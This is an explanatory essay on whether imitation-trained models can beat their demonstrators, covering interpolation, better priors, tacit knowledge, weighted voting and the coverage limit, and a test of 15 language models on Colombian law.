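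Writing out the intermediate step helps because the model can first name the town and then answer a question about it. Some demonstrator knows the answer to each of these questions, so, as Abreu and colleagues point out, the task now requires selection rather than combination. However, two lookups that are each almost always right should give an accuracy close to 100%, and the model falls short of that. Some difficulty must therefore remain even when the model writes out the step, perhaps in recognising the single facts when they appear inside a longer question.

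### Interpolation, better priors and tacit knowledge

Cunningham describes a related way for an imitator to beat its demonstrators on numerical questions, which he calls interpolation. Suppose Anna knows that a flat with a balcony and a garage costs £300,000, and that the same flat without the balcony costs £280,000. Boris also knows the first price, and knows that the flat without the garage costs £270,000. Neither of them knows the price of the flat without a balcony or a garage. An imitator that has learned all three prices can subtract £20,000 for the balcony and £30,000 for the garage from the full price, which gives £250,000. This is correct only if each feature adds the same amount whether or not the flat has the other. If a garage adds less to the price of a flat without a balcony, the imitator will be wrong.

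The imitator also benefits because Anna and Boris record only prices they know. Cunningham conjectures that if both wrote down guesses about every flat, the imitator would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than Anna on the flats she knows and worse than Boris on the flats he knows.

In 2023 he could not think of a clear question that a language model can answer and no human can. His nearest examples were tasks, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode. GPT-3 also did fairly well in Catalan after training on only about 35 million words of it. He suspected that models could translate between two languages even if no person speaks both, but he knew of no evidence confirming this. The two-hop experiment has since provided such questions, though they are about an invented world and the model's accuracy is modest when it has to answer directly.

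An imitator may also start from better assumptions (in statistical terms, better *priors*) than its demonstrators. Suppose astronomers record many observations without noticing a cycle in them. A model trained on their records might pick up the cycle and predict the next observation better than they could. Its prediction would then depend on the prompt. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. But it might use the cycle if asked to continue a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

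Cunningham's best evidence for this came from outside language models. Research going back to the 1950s showed that simple linear regressions often made better clinical judgements than experts when both had only a few pieces of information. He knew of no clear case of a language model beating people because it had better priors. Models have since become much better at mathematics and programming, but their developers now also train them with rewards, so this progress is little evidence of what imitation alone can do.

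Cunningham's last route is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text or an attractive picture without being able to produce one. A model that accurately predicts their judgements must contain some of the same knowledge, and a computer can then search for the text or picture that the model rates highest. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He doubts that the comparison was fair, because the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' standards. Searching for high ratings also goes beyond imitation, much as training on rewards does.

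More recent evidence from Maia-2 also suggests that an imitator can have knowledge its predictions don't show. Besides retraining the model's last layer, Jiao and colleagues amplified internal features related to the chess idea that mattered in a position, such as a threat to a particular piece. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. Amplification didn't change the network's weights, so the information must already have been in the network. However, some of it may have come from strong players' games, and the method required someone to know which idea mattered in the position.

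## The highest score that combining demonstrators can reach

An imitator that picks among its demonstrators' answers, by voting or any other method, can score no higher than the share of questions that at least one demonstrator answers correctly. In practice it usually scores lower, because the answers alone rarely contain enough information to identify the right one. A model can exceed this limit only by producing answers that its demonstrators never gave.

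### Four scores and their order

Suppose each question has one right answer, which earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. The expected reward $r_x(f_i)$ is then the probability that demonstrator $i$ answers question $x$ correctly. Four scores describe what a pool of demonstrators can do.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Best demonstrator overall | $\max_i \mathbb{E}_x[r_x(f_i)]$ |
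| Best demonstrator on each question | $\mathbb{E}_x[\max_i r_x(f_i)]$ |
| Vote (the imitator at temperature 0) | $\mathbb{E}_x[r_x(\hat f_{\max})]$ |
| Coverage | Share of questions on which at least one demonstrator gives the right answer, if only sometimes |

Using the best demonstrator overall can't score higher than choosing the best demonstrator for each question, because switching to whoever is best on a question never lowers the score. Choosing the best for each question can't score higher than coverage, the share of questions that at least one demonstrator sometimes answers correctly, because the chosen demonstrator's chance of being right is at most 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest. The vote can't exceed coverage either, because it only selects answers that some demonstrator sometimes gives.

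No other ordering always holds, as three invented pools show.

| Demonstrators | Best overall | Best on each question | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer and a doctor, each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Three people who never change their answers, each wrong on a different third of the questions | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
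| One person who is always right, and two who always give the same wrong answer on half the questions | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the first pool, the lawyer and the doctor answer every question equally often, so the right answer always has an average probability of 0.7 and wins the vote. The vote therefore beats even a referee who sends each question to the right specialist, because the specialist is still wrong one time in ten. In the third pool, the vote does far worse than the best person because the other two outvote him.

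An imitator can beat the best demonstrator on a question only at a temperature below 1. At temperature 1, its score on the question is a weighted average of the demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them, whatever share of the answers each person supplies. Specialisation can therefore at most bring the imitator up to the level of the best demonstrator on each question.

This level resembles Cunningham's "super-strong" standard. If the best demonstrator on a question sometimes makes mistakes, removing those mistakes is enough to meet the standard. Cunningham thinks that reducing noise and combining expertise are not enough, which would be true for demonstrators who never change their answers.

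### The limit on choosing among answers

No rule for choosing among the demonstrators' answers can exceed coverage, and lowering the temperature doesn't change this. An answer that nobody gives has a probability of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. More generally, changing the temperature never changes the order of the answers. If one answer is less likely than another at temperature 1, it remains less likely at every lower temperature. (Under the softmax formula that Zhang and colleagues use, answers that nobody gives do receive some probability above temperature 0, but never more than any other answer.)

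Coverage also depends on how many answers the rule can use. If the lawyer and the doctor answer a question only once each, the chance that at least one of them is right is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95\%$. The imitator can score 100% because it was trained on many answers from each of them.

A pool of demonstrators can have high coverage even if none of them knows anything. Suppose 15 people guess at random on questions with four options. At least one of them is right on $1 - 0.75^{15} = 98.7\%$ of the questions, but a vote among them is right only 25% of the time. Adding guessers brings coverage as close to 100% as we like. Coverage is an upper limit on the score from choosing among the demonstrators' answers, but it is a poor guide to how high a score is achievable.

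### The ideal vote

How much a vote can achieve depends on what we know about the voters. Consider questions with two options, equally likely to be right, and demonstrators who err independently. Suppose also that we know the accuracy $p_i$ of each of them. Let $S_1$ be the people who choose option 1 and $S_2$ those who choose option 2. The odds that option 1 is right are

$$\prod_{i \in S_1}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \Bigg/ \prod_{j \in S_2}\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

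because each vote multiplies the odds by that person's own odds of being right. The ideal rule chooses option 1 when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the rule is a weighted vote in which person $i$ has weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Nitzan and Paroush showed that this vote is optimal in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *Consistency of weighted majority votes* by Berend and Kontorovich (2013) contains a short proof. For any pattern of votes, either the people in $S_1$ are right and the others wrong, or the reverse. A rule that uses only the votes must pick one of these explanations, and the weighted vote always picks the more probable one.

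With two options, a person who is right half the time has zero weight, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts against the option they choose. If there are $m$ options and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same reasoning gives a weight of $\log\frac{(m-1)p_i}{1-p_i}$. With four options, someone who is right 40% of the time still has a positive weight.

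In an invented example, five people answer independently. One is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 70% of the time.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 89.0% |
| Best person alone | 90.0% |
| Ideal vote | 91.7% |
| Coverage, with one answer each | 99.9% |

The best person has odds of 9 and each of the others has odds of 2.33. If three of the others disagree with him and one agrees, the combined odds are $2.33^3 = 12.7$ against his answer and $9 \times 2.33 = 21$ for it, so his answer wins. If all four disagree with him, their combined odds of 29.6 outweigh his 9. The ideal rule is therefore to follow the best person unless everyone else disagrees with him. This rule corrects a wrong answer from him in 2.4% of cases and overrules a right one in 0.7%.

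The simple majority does worse than the best person because it lets any three people overrule him. It is ideal only when the three people with the smallest weights together outweigh the other two. If one person's weight exceeds the sum of all the others, the ideal rule is to follow that person alone. No other way of combining the votes does better than the ideal vote, so it never does worse than the simple majority or the best person. But in the example it is still far below coverage.

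Berend and Kontorovich also show when the ideal vote becomes reliable. They define the committee potential

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and prove that the chance of error is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$. They also prove a lower bound, which implies that the error approaches zero only if $\Phi$ grows without limit. Either one nearly perfect person or a great many slightly competent ones can make $\Phi$ large. The upper bound is loose for small groups. In the example it allows an error of 46%, while the actual error is 8.3%.

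These weights require the demonstrators' errors to be independent. If errors are correlated, the ideal rule must account for the whole pattern of votes and how often each combination of errors occurs. Turkmen and colleagues prove that when errors are independent, the best committee of a given size consists of the most accurate candidates. This may not hold when errors are correlated. Their formula for very large groups shows that shared errors can prevent even the ideal rule from becoming perfect.

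### Why plain imitation misses the ideal vote

In the example with five people, an imitator at temperature 0 is right 89.0% of the time if everyone supplies the same amount of data and never changes their answers. It learns only the share of answers for each option, so it can't tell whether the best person is in the majority or the minority of a three-to-two split. The ideal vote treats those two cases differently. No rule based only on the split can do better than 89.0% here, because the majority is always more likely to be right than the minority.

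The imitator would do better if the best person supplied more of the data. If he supplied between two and four times as much as each of the others, his answer would win if at least one other person agreed with it and lose if all four opposed it. The imitator would then happen to match the ideal vote and score 91.7%. If he supplied more than four times as much, the imitator would copy him and score 90%.

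To use the ideal weights deliberately, we need to know who gave each answer and how accurate each person is. One way to estimate accuracy is to check some of each person's answers. If a person gets $k$ of $m$ test questions right, the obvious estimate of $p$ is $k/m$. But this estimate is unreliable when there are few test questions, and someone who got them all right would receive an infinite weight. For such cases, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cruder weight of $k/m - \frac{1}{2}$, which works even with one checked answer per person but can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. They also show that when we have only estimates, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies.

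### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

People's accuracy can sometimes be estimated without knowing any of the right answers. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, uses questions that several people have answered to estimate the right answers together with each person's pattern of errors (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). It can start by provisionally treating the majority's answers as right and estimating how often each person errs. It then uses these error rates to reweight the votes, which gives new provisional answers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

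This can work because accurate people agree with one another more often than inaccurate people do. Take three people who answer questions with two options, err independently, and are equally accurate whichever option is right. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of questions on which persons $i$ and $j$ agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

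Combining the equations for the three pairs gives the accuracy of person 1:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Suppose person 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of the questions, while persons 2 and 3 agree with each other on 58%. The right-hand side is $0.32 \times 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64$, so $2p_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and person 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for each of the others. (Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreements, so we also have to assume that people are right more often than not.)

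The method fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose persons 2 and 3 are still right 70% of the time but copy all their answers from the same textbook. They agree with each other on every question, and each still agrees with person 1 on 66%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for them and only 66% for person 1. A vote with the resulting weights would always follow the textbook, as a simple majority would, and be right 70% of the time, although person 1 alone is right 90% of the time.

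Committees of language models, whose errors often coincide, have the same problem. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a newer method called CARE builds a model of shared bias and correlation without needing the right answers. But such a method has to assume something about the form of the shared errors, because if every model gives the same wrong answer, their answers look exactly as they would if it were right.

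A few checked answers can therefore be very valuable. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* finds that using them to adjust the weights of all the judges usually works better than using them to select a smaller panel of the most accurate judges.

Dawid and Skene's method needs no right answers, but it does need a record of who gave each answer, which a pure imitator lacks.

### Fifteen language models on Colombian law

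A test of 15 language models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) shows how far real votes fall below coverage. The models answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each, at temperature 0 and without internet access.

| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model | 90.5% |
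| Coverage | 98.4% |

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a good choice for someone who couldn't tell which model was best. It still got about 19 fewer questions right than the best model.

Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing among the three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Unequal skill alone does not explain the result, because if models with these accuracies had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions and the vote would have easily beaten the best model.

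They conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no method can recover them from the votes without an answer key. Neither part of this conclusion follows from the results. Coverage of 98.4% is almost exactly what 15 random guessers would achieve, so it isn't good evidence of collective knowledge. And they report results only for a plain majority vote. The four strongest models agreed closely with one another, while the two weakest agreed less with the rest. A method like Dawid and Skene's might have used this pattern to give the strongest models more weight, although the models' shared errors could also have led it to wrong answers.

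The coverage figure partly reflects the quality of the questions. All 15 models failed on five of them. According to Manrique and colleagues, one of these probably required a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models tended to avoid such options.

The voters in this experiment are language models, and nobody trained an imitator on their answers. The experiment shows how large the gap between a vote and coverage can be, but not how large it is for the people whose writing a model imitates.

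### Tasks in which demonstrators can take turns

In a task with several steps, the limit depends on whether we count each step or the whole task as an answer. Suppose a task succeeds only if two steps are both right. Demonstrator A always gets the first step right and the second wrong, and demonstrator B does the reverse. Neither ever succeeds, so coverage is zero if the answer is the whole task. But coverage of the individual steps is 100%, and a learner that follows A on the first step and B on the second always succeeds.

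In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020), Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal examine when a learner should switch between demonstrators, whom they call oracles. Let $V^k(s)$ be the total reward that demonstrator $k$ can expect to collect from situation $s$ to the end. A rule they call *max-following* takes the action of whichever demonstrator has the highest $V^k(s)$, and chooses again at every step. They prove that its own expected total satisfies

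$$V^{\text{follow}}(s) \ge \max_k V^k(s)$$

in every situation, so it does at least as well as every demonstrator.

We can see why by working backwards. The rule matches whichever demonstrator is best at the last step. At the step before, it takes the action the best demonstrator would take, and then does at least as well as that demonstrator would by continuing alone. Its total is therefore at least as high as that demonstrator's, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

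Max-following can still miss a good combination. In the two-step task, A and B both expect a total of zero at the start, so the rule has no reason to prefer A. If it follows B, it gets the first step wrong and the task fails. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, *max-aggregation*, which looks one step ahead. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_k V^k(s')\Big]$$

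where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. After a right first step, B could finish the task, so the value of the right action is 1, while a wrong first step is worth 0. The rule therefore chooses the right first step and completes the task. It too does at least as well as every demonstrator. It can even improve on a demonstrator who is better than the others in every situation, whom max-following would merely copy. But neither rule is always better than the other.

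Both rules require information that a pure imitator lacks. Max-aggregation requires knowing the consequences of each action and how well each demonstrator would do afterwards. To estimate this, Cheng and colleagues' learning algorithm acts for a while, hands over to a randomly chosen demonstrator at a random moment, and records the rewards until the task ends. It doesn't need to see the demonstrator's actions, whereas a pure imitator sees those actions but not the rewards. Cheng and colleagues report that their algorithm learned simulated control tasks much faster with help from several weak demonstrators, but it used rewards, so the gain is not evidence of what imitation can do by itself.

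### Can a combination be new?

Zhang and colleagues expected people worried about superintelligence to cite their work as evidence of a threat, so they caution that removing errors is not evidence of novel solutions. They add that they have not shown that a low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. The limit set by coverage supports their caution, because under the assumptions of their theory, the model at temperature 0 gives only answers that at least one demonstrator gave.

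That argument applies only to questions in the training data. Most positions from the middle of a chess game don't appear there, so the model can't choose its move by a vote among recorded answers to that position. Familiar kinds of moves can also add up to a game that nobody has played before. Whether such a game counts as a novel solution depends on how much novelty we require.

A stronger reply is that a model can compose what it learned from the demonstrators. On the two-hop questions that Abreu and colleagues devised, a rule that chose among the demonstrators' own answers would have scored zero, but the model did better than guessing the most common answer. Cunningham makes the general point that a language model may be able to answer questions that none of the writers of its training text could.

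The two sides disagree less than it may seem. The two-hop experiment shows that a model can give answers that none of its demonstrators knew. Zhang and colleagues' caution is about answers that no human expert could work out. The two-hop answers don't meet that standard, because anyone who learned both facts could work them out. But combining familiar facts can still be valuable if nobody has thought to do it, and a person may never be able to search as many combinations as a computer can.

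When an AI system of 2026 outperforms experts, that usually doesn't show what imitation alone can do, because developers also train such systems by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in a 2022 account that Cunningham cites, are an early example. OpenAI trained one model to predict how people would rate an answer, then trained its language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Such training can reward an answer that too few demonstrators gave for it to win a vote, or one that none of them gave. To isolate the effect of imitation, one would have to compare the model's performance before reinforcement learning with that of the people who wrote its training text.
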